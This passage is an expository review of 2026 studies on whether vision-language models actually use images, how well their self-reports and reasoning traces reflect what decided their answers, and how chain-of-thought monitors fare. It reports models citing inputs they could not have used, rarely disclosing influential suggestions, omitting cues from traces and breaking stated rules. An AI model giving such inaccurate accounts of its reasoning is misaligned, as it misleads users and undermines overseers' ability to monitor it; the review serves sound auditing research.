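Here *a* is the answer, *q* the question, *v* an image, and *p̂*(*v* | *q*) how likely that image is for that question, given the training data. The formula would explain a result from Asadi and colleagues, who asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of nonexistent medical image, 200 times for each kind. It named diseases much more often than it reported a normal result, and medical images tend to be collected because they show something wrong.

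Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested later models in *Detect Before You Leap*. A quarter of their 19,004 inputs had the right image, and the rest had a black or wrong one. They report failures as a share of all inputs, so the table shows their figures converted to shares of the inputs with a black or wrong image.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to classify the image first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
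| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 100% | 79% |

The ordinary-prompt column overstates the problem because the judge looked only for expressions of uncertainty, so a confident and correct description of the wrong picture counted as a failure. In the other column, a failure means that the model labeled an unsuitable image as related to the question. Those results show that the stronger models can usually recognize a mismatch when asked about it. They often had information about the image that their ordinary answers left out.

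A model that invents an image when it has none may still use the images it gets. Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't claiming models never use images. To find out whether a model used an image, an auditor has to compare its answers to the same question with and without the image.

### How much accuracy survives without images

Asadi and colleagues made this comparison for four models on six benchmarks, dividing each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, with individual benchmarks ranging from 60% to 99%.

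These ratios include lucky guesses. For example, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro correctly without images, or 47.9%, compared with 76.0% with them, a ratio of 63%. But each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to 45% (22.9 / 51.0). The problem is bigger on yes/no benchmarks, where a model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them would still get a ratio of 71%.

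Guessing doesn't explain everything. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test, it beat every multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions and options must have contained patterns that pointed to the answers.

GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested when it was told that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess than when the image was left out without notice. An auditor who tells the model about the removal may therefore overestimate how much the image contributed.

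Replacing images with noise produces similar results. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of images that defy common sense, such as a burning ice cube, and a comparison set of ordinary scenes. With every image replaced by noise, eight models still averaged above 95% on common-sense questions about the ordinary scenes. They did far worse on questions about what was odd in the strange scenes, where common sense doesn't reveal which strange thing the image showed.

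The two sets asked different kinds of questions, so the gap doesn't come only from the scenes. The scoring program also recorded option A whenever it found no answer. If a model replied that it saw only noise, the program would count the reply as A and mark it correct whenever A was the right option. This default can't produce a score of 95% unless A was nearly always right, but it hides refusals, which an auditor would want to see.

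### Blurring the image step by step

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tried to remove chance matches by requiring an answer to survive a whole sequence of changes. They blurred each image at seven increasing strengths and counted an answer as unchanged only if

*A*₁ = *A*₂ = … = *A*₈,

where *A*₁ is the answer to the clear image and the others are the answers at each blur level. In one example, a model answered A, A, A, C, C, A, C, A. Its last answer matches its first, so a single test at the strongest blur would count it as unchanged, but the sequence rule doesn't. On a yes/no question, a random guess matches the original answer half the time, while seven independent guesses all match it only once in 128 tries.

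They tested three small models on twelve benchmarks:

| Model | Same answer at the strongest blur | Same answer at every level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 49.2% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 57.6% | 48.1% |

The strongest blur makes the outlines of objects unrecognizable, so the models did not need fine detail for many of their answers. The stricter rule lowers the share of answers that appear stable by 9 to 17 percentage points. More answers stayed the same when gray squares covered parts of the images: between 48% and 65% did not change as the squares grew to cover three quarters of the image, though the uncovered parts remained sharp.

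Zhou, Zhang and Wang go too far in calling the stricter figure a conservative lower bound on how insensitive the models are to visual detail, because a model's answers to blurred images aren't independent guesses. A model may give a default answer whenever the image is unclear, and that answer will be the same at every level of blur.

Their results on RePOPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in the picture, show the problem. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct, while overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% at the strongest blur. A model that used every clear image correctly, and answered "no" when it couldn't make out the object, would produce similar results. If half the correct answers were "no", about half of its answers would never change, nearly all of those would be correct, and its accuracy on the blurred pictures would fall to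 about 50%.

Wrong answers that persist as the image changes are better evidence that a model ignored something visible. When asked what some cows were eating, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "hay" at every blur level, although the benchmark's correct answer was "grains". The researchers also used pairs of pictures that differed only in a count, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich edited to have three. The 3B model answered correctly for 138 of the unedited pictures, but gave the same number for the edited versions of 131 of them.

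### Questions that need the image

Other benchmarks give almost the opposite result. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, took 540 images and their original questions from 21 public datasets. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a new, harder question for each image without seeing the original one. Six open models answered both sets with and without the images:

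| Model | Original, with image | Original, no image | New, with image | New, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 8.7% | 42.0% | 3.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 3.7% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 47.2% | 7.0% | 13.2% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 45.7% | 5.6% | 12.6% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 39.8% | 5.4% | 15.2% | 2.6% |

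On the original questions, these models got most of their correct answers only when they had the image. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision is also the model that almost never expressed doubt about an unsuitable image in the tests by Miah and colleagues, so a model can be willing to answer without the right image and still need it to answer correctly.

Singla and colleagues conclude that nobody could answer these questions from the text alone. The scores don't quite establish that, because they count a refusal as wrong, and a model that refused might have scored higher by guessing. The researchers also didn't run the larger commercial models without images, because of the cost.

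The new questions show why a small drop in accuracy can be misleading. Phi-4 lost only 7 points on them without the image, because it had scored just 10% with it. It may have used every image and misread most of them. To measure whether a model uses the image, rather than how well it reads it, an auditor should count how many answers change when the image is removed, including the wrong ones.

The benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues criticize also provide evidence that models use images. They removed every question that any of three commercial models had answered correctly without the image, which left 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro. With the images restored, the three models answered 67% to 73% of the remaining questions correctly. The filter removed 75% of the questions, but this is weaker evidence against the benchmark than it seems, because three models guessing independently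 among four options would remove 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, by luck.

How much an image can matter depends on how far the question leaves the answer open. Ahmed and colleagues express this as

*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*),

where *H* measures uncertainty about the answer *A*, first given only the question *Q* and then given the image *V* as well. If a question has two equally likely answers and the image settles it, the image is worth 1 bit. If one answer is right 95% of the time, the image is worth at most 0.29 bits. In their own tests, images raised accuracy by anything from 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the domain. A single figure for how much a model uses images therefore means little unless it comes with a description of the questions.

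### Why the photograph may have been used anyway

Suppose two models learned in training that the Marden Street library dates from 1907. Model A reads the plaque when it can and otherwise relies on memory. Model B always answers from memory.

| What the auditor shows | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The original photograph | 1907, from the plaque | 1907, from memory |
| No photograph | 1907, from memory | 1907, from memory |
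| The photograph, too blurred to read | 1907, from memory | 1907, from memory |
| The photograph, with the plaque edited to 1912 | 1912 | 1907 |

No amount of withholding distinguishes these models, because model A has a backup source that it uses when the photograph is gone. If the encyclopedia passage is still in the input, it can serve as a backup even for a model that never learned the date. The edited plaque does distinguish them, but it reintroduces the contradiction that withholding was meant to avoid.

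Models can also differ in why their answers stay unchanged. Using visual illusions, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* that GPT-5's answers persisted because memory overrode the image, while the results for Qwen models pointed to limits in visual processing.

A changed answer can also mislead. Suppose the model answers "1907" with the photograph and "I can't see a photograph" without it. The model may still have recalled the year from memory and only needed some picture to be present before it would answer. To check, the auditor can substitute a photograph of another library with no legible date. If the model still answers "1907", it didn't need the original photograph to give that answer.

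If the model gives a different year when the photograph is missing, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have read the image in the first run or invented both answers. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026), which trains detectors on models' internal activity, labels such cases ambiguous.

For the library, the auditor should ask for the year rather than whether the building is older than 1910, since a yes/no answer will often match by chance. The auditor should record refusals separately from new answers, and should also record the citation, which none of these studies asked the models to provide. If the auditor replaces the photograph with a black rectangle and the assistant answers "1907" and cites the photograph, that citation is false, wherever the year came from. This shows that the assistant will cite a picture it could not have used, although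 it may still have read the plaque in the original run.

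## Asking the model which input decided its answer

An auditor could also ask the assistant directly whether "1907" came from the photograph or the encyclopedia passage. The reply is a self-report that itself needs checking. Javadov and colleagues make it checkable by having the model commit to specific answers. In the library example, the model would state which year it would have given from the photograph alone and which from the passage alone. The auditor would then ask the question with each source alone and compare the results with the model's stated answers.

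### Two kinds of report

In backward-looking reports, the model receives both inputs and, in a single reply, answers the question and states the answer it would have given from each input alone. In forward-looking reports, the model receives only one input, answers the question, and states what it would answer if it also had the other input. It must also label its input "sufficient", meaning the missing input would not change its answer, or "insufficient", meaning it would.

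The researchers then run the conditions the model described, using a plain prompt that asks only for an answer. When they ask for a report on both inputs, they tell the model that describing an input is not the same as using it, and that it is normal to find one input irrelevant. The model also explains in prose what its answer rests on, but only the specific answers count towards the score.

They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 2 to 35 billion parameters, on four tasks:

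- film genres: choose genres from a plot summary and a poster (300 films, 625 plot summaries);
- parity: decide whether a function is even, odd or neither, from its formula and its graph (384 functions);
- maximum flow: calculate how much can pass through a network, from a table of capacities and a drawing (128 networks);
- driving: answer a multiple-choice question about a traffic scene from six camera images, which the researchers split into two sets of three (55 questions).

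In the parity and flow tasks, the text and the picture contain the same information, so either should be enough to answer the question. For 52 of the driving questions, annotators had marked the camera that supports the answer, so the evidence is known to come from that camera.

### Looking back

The table uses the four-outcome rule, which classifies each case by which inputs reproduce the joint answer on their own. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of cases that fall in that row according to the models' reports, and the second is the percentage according to their behaviour.

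| What reproduces the joint answer | Film genres | Parity | Maximum flow | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text (or camera set A) | 48.8 / 25.5 | 5.5 / 17.9 | 6.5 / 28.7 | 30.4 / 21.6 |
| Only the image (or camera set B) | 8.3 / 16.9 | 1.8 / 0.9 | 3.1 / 5.8 | 27.2 / 14.3 |
| Either one | 28.6 / 19.6 | 92.6 / 80.9 | 88.3 / 54.6 | 41.3 / 59.3 |
| Neither one | 14.3 / 38.0 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 2.1 / 10.9 | 1.1 / 4.9 |

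When the models assigned film genres, neither input alone was enough to produce the same genres in 38.0% of cases, but the models' reports implied this in only 14.3%. The models most often claimed that the plot alone would have been enough.

These are totals, so they can match even when individual reports are wrong. Javadov and colleagues give case-by-case agreement only for the two smallest Gemma models, whose reports and behaviour fell in the same row in about 42% of film cases and 27% of flow cases.

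Part of the film result comes from the exact-match rule for genre lists. When the researchers accepted lists with 75% overlap, the "neither" row for the eight open models was 9.1% in the reports and 30.6% in behaviour. At 50% overlap, the figures were 0.5% and 3.1%, although that rule accepts a list twice as long as the original. The models seem to understate how often they need both inputs, but many of these cases may involve a small change to a list rather than a real combination of plot and poster.

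Memory also complicates the film task, because the rule counts a remembered answer as "either one". Given only a film's title, the open models scored 60% to 93% as high as they did with both inputs.

### Looking forward

Here the models had one input and predicted whether the other would change their answer. The table shows median percentages for each task over 20 settings (ten models, each with one or the other input missing). Precision is the share of "insufficient" claims that were right, meaning that the missing input did change the answer. Recall is the share of changed answers for which the model had said "insufficient".

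| Task | Predicted change | Actual change | "Insufficient" claims | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6 | 70.1 | 11.6 | 77.6 | 13.9 |
| Parity | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.1 | 29.4 | 0.0 |
| Maximum flow | 0.0 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Driving | 1.8 | 28.7 | 16.5 | 100.0 | 58.6 |

In 78 of the 80 settings, restoring the missing input changed more answers than the model had predicted. In the other two, the model predicted no changes and there were none.

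Javadov and colleagues conclude that models recognise insufficient evidence accurately but rarely flag it. The film results give little support to the claim about accuracy. When about 70% of answers change anyway, a random flag is right about 70% of the time, and the median improvement over that for the eight open models was only 6.4 percentage points. Recall was also close to chance. The models flagged 11.6% of cases and caught 13.9% of the changes, while flagging as many cases at random would catch about 11.6%. The driving results are better evidence that the models can detect when something is missing. There, the models flagged 16.5% of cases and caught 58.6% of the changes, though each setting has only 55 questions.

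The main risk for users is an answer that would change with more input but comes with no warning. In the median film setting, 86.1% of the answers that later changed came with a claim that the input was sufficient. If an assistant finds only the encyclopedia passage and calls it sufficient, the user has no reason to look for a photograph that would have changed the answer.

On the parity and flow tasks, the second input adds no information, so a prediction of no change would be correct for a model that read both inputs equally well. It is wrong for these models because they read pictures less well than text. On the flow task, their accuracy was a median of 31.6 points higher with the table than with the drawing. The models may therefore be reporting what the inputs contain rather than what they can do with them.

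### Where the reports beat behaviour

The results on the driving questions favoured the models. Their reports singled out one camera set in 291 of 504 cases, and that set included the annotated camera in 283 of the 291 (97.3%). Their behaviour singled out one set in only 175 cases, and that set included the annotated camera in 152 of them (86.9%). The annotated camera does affect the models' accuracy, which was a median of 27.9 points higher with the set that included it than with the other set.

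The evidence can be identified from behaviour less often, mainly because in 305 of the 504 cases the model gave the same answer with either camera set alone as with both. With four options, a model that lacks the relevant image can still reach that answer by inference or luck.

If a report is true only when it matches what the model does, some of the reports that named the right camera set are false. Suppose a truck blocks the lane ahead, and the model reports that it would choose "move right" from the set with the front camera and "not enough evidence" from the other set. If it chooses "move right" from both, the report is false. But the report still identifies which images the user should look at, so it is more useful for checking the answer than a correct report that either set would have produced it.

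The driving reports are therefore better evidence that models can find an image that supports an answer than that they can report which image they relied on. A model could find the relevant image after answering, just as a separate citation step finds a matching passage. It could also do fairly well by always naming the set with the front camera, which would be right at least 73% of the time because the annotated camera was the front one in 38 of the 52 questions. The models' 97.3% is well above that, but it covers only cases where they named a single set.

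### What the prompts changed

Asking for a report can change the answer. With one input on the film task, the open models gave a different genre list in a median of 59.8% of cases when they also had to write a report. On the flow task with both inputs, asking for a report lowered their accuracy by a median of 18.4 points. This effect could inflate the results above, because the forward comparison takes its first answer from the reporting prompt and its second from the plain one. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using the same prompt for both answers. The open models' median change on films was 71.0% with the reporting prompt and 60.6% with the plain one, compared with a predicted 8.8%.

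The gap remains after that check, but an auditor still can't assume that a report describes the answer the assistant would have given if it hadn't been asked for one. The experiment also lacks a control with an irrelevant input. If an unrelated poster changed nearly as many genre lists as the correct poster, most of the changes would come from unstable answers rather than from information in the poster.

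In the main results, the size of the gap between predicted and actual change depends a good deal on one sentence in the prompt. The standard prompt included a sentence telling models with one input that repeating their answer was expected whenever the missing input would add nothing. Removing that sentence for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B raised the median predicted change on films from 10.3% to 32.0%, compared with an actual change of 68.8%. Across four alternative wordings, actual change exceeded the prediction in 52 of 64 comparisons, matched it in 8 and fell short in 4, so the tendency to underestimate is fairly robust.

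All the main results also come from models that answered without extended reasoning. In a rerun with reasoning, the two smallest Gemma models still underestimated change in every setting, and the median gap stayed nearly the same. But reasoning had one large effect: when Gemma 4 E2B had only the poster, its rate of "insufficient" claims rose from 5.9% to 56.7% and its recall from 6.2% to 58.1%. Javadov and colleagues did not test GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning, so the figures may understate what commercial assistants can report when they reason first.

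### What a report draws on

A model's reports could match its behaviour every time without showing that the model has access to how it reached its answers. It might predict its behaviour as an outsider would, from what the sources contain and how such questions are usually answered. Javadov and colleagues therefore claim only to measure whether reports agree with behaviour.

To see what such reports depend on, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, looked inside four text models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question, and then reported whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each piece of text, and it draws on them when it produces later text. The researchers edited these stored results after the answer but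 before the question about its source:

- when they removed the document's stored results, or replaced them with those of a different document, no report changed;
- when they replaced the stored results for the question and answer with those from a run that had the same words but a different kind of document, every report changed to match that other run.

These models therefore produced the report using information left over from answering, not by rereading the document. A truthful report would need information of that kind, but it might record only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. For example, a model that already knew the capital of France, and also had a document stating it, reported the document as its source. The experiment doesn't show whether the model needed the document. The researchers also kept only runs with the expected answer and report, so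 their results don't measure how often such reports are accurate.

### From two inputs to ten sources

A RAG assistant may have ten sources in its input, several of them containing the same fact. No published study appears to have asked a multimodal model to report whether its answer relied on each of ten retrieved sources, then rerun the question to check those reports. The closest tests use only text and fewer sources.

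In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) had models end each answer with a "RELIED ON" line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none" if the model had used only its own knowledge. The researchers also asked each question four times without the information. They counted the information as influential if the model gave the answer it pointed to when the information was supplied, but at most once in the four runs without it. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without the information, or did not give it even with the information.

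They tested eleven commercial models on 1,708 questions, each with an answer suggested by the user. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: how often a model names influential suggestions, and how often it leaves out the others. A model that always or never names the suggestion scores 0.50. The eleven models scored 0.50 to 0.66, including these:

| Model | Named influential suggestions | Named other suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
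|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |

Most of these models rarely disclosed that a user's suggestion had changed their answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, instead over-reported the influence of passages that argued for a wrong answer. It named the passage in 98% of cases when the passage was influential, but also in 65% when it was not. An auditor should expect citations to err more in this direction, since the "RELIED ON" line is much like a citation marker and models attach markers freely. Stating the criterion more strictly in the prompt helped Qwen3-8B only slightly on user suggestions and did not help two other open models.

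Zhou and colleagues also gave three open models two pieces of information that supported different answers. The models' reports of which piece they had relied on had a balanced accuracy of 0.61 to 0.67. With three pieces, the two models with published results scored 0.74 and 0.78, so extra sources don't necessarily make reports less accurate. But a model can score well by naming whichever piece agrees with its answer. That shortcut doesn't help when only pieces supporting the model's answer are scored, and on those the scores with two pieces were 0.48 to 0.56, about chance. Retrieved sources often agree with each other, and a model using the shortcut would then credit all of them.

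Like any test that removes one source at a time, the definition of influence can also mislead when sources agree. If the plaque and the passage both read 1907, the correct line would be "RELIED ON: none", which a user would take to mean the model answered from memory. The definition works for a single suggestion, but for overlapping documents it needs the sufficiency runs that Javadov and colleagues use.

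A test with four sources suggests that models don't always weight sources the way they say they would. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace chat in which one source disagreed with the other three about a figure, such as customer retention. In some runs they asked which source the model would rely on most. In others they asked for an estimate and measured how far the dissenting source pulled it, from 0 (the average of the other three) to 1 (the dissenting source's figure). When the dissenting source described a plausible method but gave impossible statistics, Qwen 32B chose it as the most reliable 76% of the time. Yet its pull on Qwen's estimates was only 0.24, about the same as the 0.25 that equal weighting would give. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98% and 0.48. These are averages over separate runs, so they don't test whether a model can correctly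 report what it relied on for a particular answer.

An auditor who reruns the model four times for each of ten sources would need 40 extra answers per question, and would still miss sources that matter only in combination. Zhou and colleagues found that one rerun without the suggestion nearly always gave the same verdict as four, though they call that estimate optimistic.

Testing only the source that the assistant cites would take fewer runs. If it cites the photograph, the auditor can ask it to predict its answer from the photograph alone, from the other nine sources, and from no sources, then run all three. If the answer stays the same without the photograph, the run with no sources helps show whether the photograph was redundant or the assistant could have answered from memory.

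The model could also run these conditions itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are very poor at estimating what they would have decided in other circumstances, and proposes letting a model query itself with the relevant input removed. An assistant that can do this could report how it answered without the photograph instead of guessing, and an auditor could check a log of the extra queries to confirm that it ran them.

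## Reading the model's reasoning for what it used

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or trace, before they answer. The trace often refers to sources, though unlike a self-report, it isn't a reply to a question about them. In the library example, the trace might contain the sentence "The plaque reads 1907", and an auditor would want to know whether this shows that the answer came from the photograph.

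To test how far traces can be trusted, researchers add a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. The cue is usually something that shouldn't matter, such as a hint that names one of the options. Each question appears in two versions, one with the cue pointing to the right answer and one to a wrong answer. If the model gets the first version right and the second wrong, they conclude it followed the cue. The mention rate is the share of these cases in which the reasoning gives the cue as a reason for the answer. A trace that mentions the cue only to dismiss it doesn't count.

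Some answers change by chance, though. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same input can produce different answers and explanations, which faithfulness tests tend not to account for. Suppose the answer changes toward the cue in 30 pairs and away from it in 10. The 10 changes away from the cue must be due to chance, so about 10 of the 30 changes toward it probably are too. Even a model that always disclosed the cue's influence would then have a mention rate of about 67%.

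### Cues in the text and in the image

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, ran this test with 100 questions about which of two boxed objects in a picture is closer to the camera. Each text cue had a rough counterpart in the image:

| Text cue | Image cue |
|---|---|
| A hint in the question | A hint written on the picture |
| Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
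| The order of the options | Which object is on the left |

The paper tested twelve models. The eight that had no reinforcement learning for reasoning effectively never mentioned the cue, however much it affected their accuracy. The other four (QVQ, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) mentioned cues far more often, but image cues less often than text cues. They almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or the position of an object. The paper shows these rates in charts without listing the values.

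It does give numbers for two sets of ordinary photographs. In one, models had to classify birds as land birds or water birds, and the background could mislead them. In the other, they had to say whether a celebrity was blond, and blond hair is more common among the women in that set.

| Cue | Accuracy lost when the cue misleads | Traces that give the cue as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Background, for type of bird | 7 to 64 points | 41% to 94% |
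| Gender, for hair colour | −4 to 10 points | 0% to 1% |

All twelve models often mentioned the background, which is an image cue, so models don't leave a cue out just because it is visual. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention the cues that seem reasonable to use. If that's right, a model will readily name a retrieved photograph as its reason, since it is supposed to answer from retrieved sources. It will be less likely to mention that it chose a source because that source was listed first.

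Both rates are harder to interpret because these photographs don't come in matched pairs, so we can't tell which answers the cue changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the background as a reason in 70% of traces but lost only 7 points when the background misled it, which suggests it often named a cue it didn't need. Gender had little effect on accuracy, so many of the traces that don't give it as a reason may be correct.

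Balasubramanian and colleagues also found traces in which the model reasons towards the right answer and then switches. In one, the model noted that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. A switch like this can reveal an influence that the model never mentions, but such switches were less common with image cues.

### Who reads the trace

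Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, used geometry problems in which the image contained the whole question. The only other information was a misleading text hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had chosen option B. They kept problems that the model usually solved without the hint, and measured the hint's effect as

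*P*(hinted answer | hint) − *P*(hinted answer | no hint),

estimated from ten answers in each condition. Most of the hints shifted answers, although the image was enough to solve the problem.

A second model then read the traces in one of two roles. As a hint monitor, it knew what the hint was and judged whether it had influenced the answer. As a modality monitor, it knew nothing about the hint and judged only whether the answer rested on the image. The better role depended on the kind of model that wrote the trace:

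- Qwen2.5-VL models, which have no special training in reasoning, rarely mentioned the hint. The modality monitor did better because their short traces often contradicted their answers. One calculated an angle of 55°, found that this wasn't an option, and chose the hinted 90°.
- Qwen3-VL-Thinking models, which do have that training, mentioned the hint more often, so the hint monitor did better. The modality monitor tended to accept their long discussions of the diagram as evidence that they had relied on it.

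Sánchez Villegas and colleagues conclude that long, fluent reasoning makes reliance on text hard to detect. Their own example suggests instead that the monitor can miss reliance that is stated in the reasoning. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking worked out from the diagram that the answer was option D, then wrote that it should follow the professor and chose C. The modality monitor classed the answer as based on the image, and its explanation shows that it mistook the model's answer for D. In a smaller check, GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same at monitoring, so using a different monitor doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

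A citation auditor has an advantage over the modality monitor because the retrieved sources are known. The auditor can ask whether the answer relied on each source by name, instead of asking whether it relied on "the image" or "the text".

For most hints, the effect and detectability were about the same whether the hint was written on the image or in the prompt. This seems to conflict with the previous experiment, where traces mentioned image cues less often, but a monitor can also detect a hint that the trace mentions only in passing.

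The reasoning can also come too late to explain the answer. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues cut reasoning traces short after each step and checked which answer the model favoured. In at least half of cases, InternVL3.5-8B had settled on its final answer before writing the first step, even in its reasoning mode. On questions it got right, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking typically settled at the sixth step. So Qwen's reasoning could have helped produce those answers, but much of InternVL's probably didn't help produce its own.

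### Claims to have looked at the image

In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model looks at an image again when its reasoning trace contains a sentence such as "Let me check the image again". They let a model reason about one image, added such a sentence to its trace, and swapped the image for a similar one with a different answer. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking got 34.1% right after the swap, compared with 88.8% when it saw only the new images. Accuracy rose to 85.4% when a user asked it to check again, so the model could still read the new image after its earlier reasoning.

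The researchers supplied the sentence about checking, so the experiment shows that the sentence doesn't make a model check. When a model writes such a sentence unprompted, it might still really be checking.

In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) left the image unchanged and inserted a false statement about it at the start of the model's reasoning. In one case, the image showed a black cap and the statement called it red. They tested ten open reasoning models on 3,000 questions, counting only those a model answered correctly both with no inserted statement and with a true one. They then repeated the test, replacing the image with text containing the same fact. The table shows how often models still answered correctly, for questions they could answer from either the image or the text.

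| Questions about | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes | 50% | 86% |
| Charts | 69% | 79% |
| Mathematics problems | 78% | 87% |

The insertion itself did little harm, since models kept 94% to 96% of their correct answers when a neutral sentence was put in the same place. Hard-to-read pictures don't explain the low recovery either. On natural scenes, recovery was only 47.5% even for questions that a model had answered with at least 99% confidence.

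On natural scenes, text's advantage over images comes partly from how the researchers wrote the text. If a scene description didn't mention the relevant fact, they added a clause stating it. In a subset of 500 descriptions, the gap between text and image was 49 points for the 110 with an added clause and still 31 points for the rest.

When the false statement began with "Looking at the image", recovery on natural scenes fell further for all ten models, from 64% to 41% for Qwen3-VL-30B. Similarly, if a model writes "The plaque reads 1907" from memory, that sentence can determine the answer without any further check of the plaque. The trace would then correctly show that the answer followed from the date, but wrongly present the date as read from the plaque.

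Traces were also poor guides to how models recovered. Two other models labelled a sample of 3,000 traces. In 55% to 61% of those that ended in the right answer, the model used the true fact without mentioning the false statement. The image had apparently corrected the answer, but the trace didn't show the correction. In a separate count, the reasoning reached the false answer in 2,914 traces, but 742 of these still ended in the right one, so their final answers didn't rest on the conclusion of the reasoning.

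### Rules that models state and then break

Researchers can also ask a model to state a rule and then check whether it follows that rule. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) made line drawings of objects and coloured between 0% and 100% of each one. They asked models, for example, how much of an object must be red for the model to call it red, and also asked for the colour of the object in each drawing. A model that states a threshold of 50% should call an apple white if 40% of it is red.

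In one case, GPT-5-mini set a threshold of 50%, described an apple as mostly white, and answered "red". According to the abstract, this model broke its rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a strong typical colour. That figure seems to be for the worst levels of colouring rather than an average, because in the results section its rule-following fell "as low as 40%".

The paper's title claims that humans follow their rules, but the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The 173 participants stated average thresholds of 52% to 60%, depending on when they answered, yet they started using the colour name at 26% to 33%. At the hardest levels, their answers matched their stated rules only about 30% of the time. Agreement was much higher when the researchers used thresholds calculated from the participants' own answers, but calculating them that way makes high agreement likely. Nemitz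 and colleagues attribute the mismatch to people's tendency to overestimate coloured areas. Three of the five models also overestimated them, so the same explanation may partly apply to those models, but not to GPT-5-mini, which estimated the areas accurately.

The comparison between familiar objects and plain shapes is more convincing. At matched amounts of colour, the models followed their rules 5 to 32 points less often for objects in their typical colours than for shapes. People followed theirs about 2 points more often for the objects, a difference that could be due to chance. Learned associations with objects such as apples seem to affect the models' answers in a way their stated rules omit. Similarly, when asked about a famous building, a model might write that it will use only the date on the plaque and then give a date learned in training.

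### Evidence that explanations are informative

These experiments look for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead whether explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

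(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The conclusion held when the predictors saw reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users.

Much of this benefit doesn't require self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other families. Models seem to have some information about themselves that outsiders lack, but about nine-tenths of the predictive value came from explanations that another model could have written.

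Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations also led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it avoided taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the groups, it chose to swerve into the men, which contradicted its explanation.

Both sets of findings can be true, because they measure different things. Suppose a hint decides 10 of a model's 100 answers and no trace mentions it, while the traces correctly describe what decided the other 90. The mention rate is 0%, but the traces are still very useful for predicting the model's behaviour. An auditor can learn something from an assistant's traces about whether it generally reads plaques, but needs more than the traces' average accuracy to establish where one particular "1907" came from.

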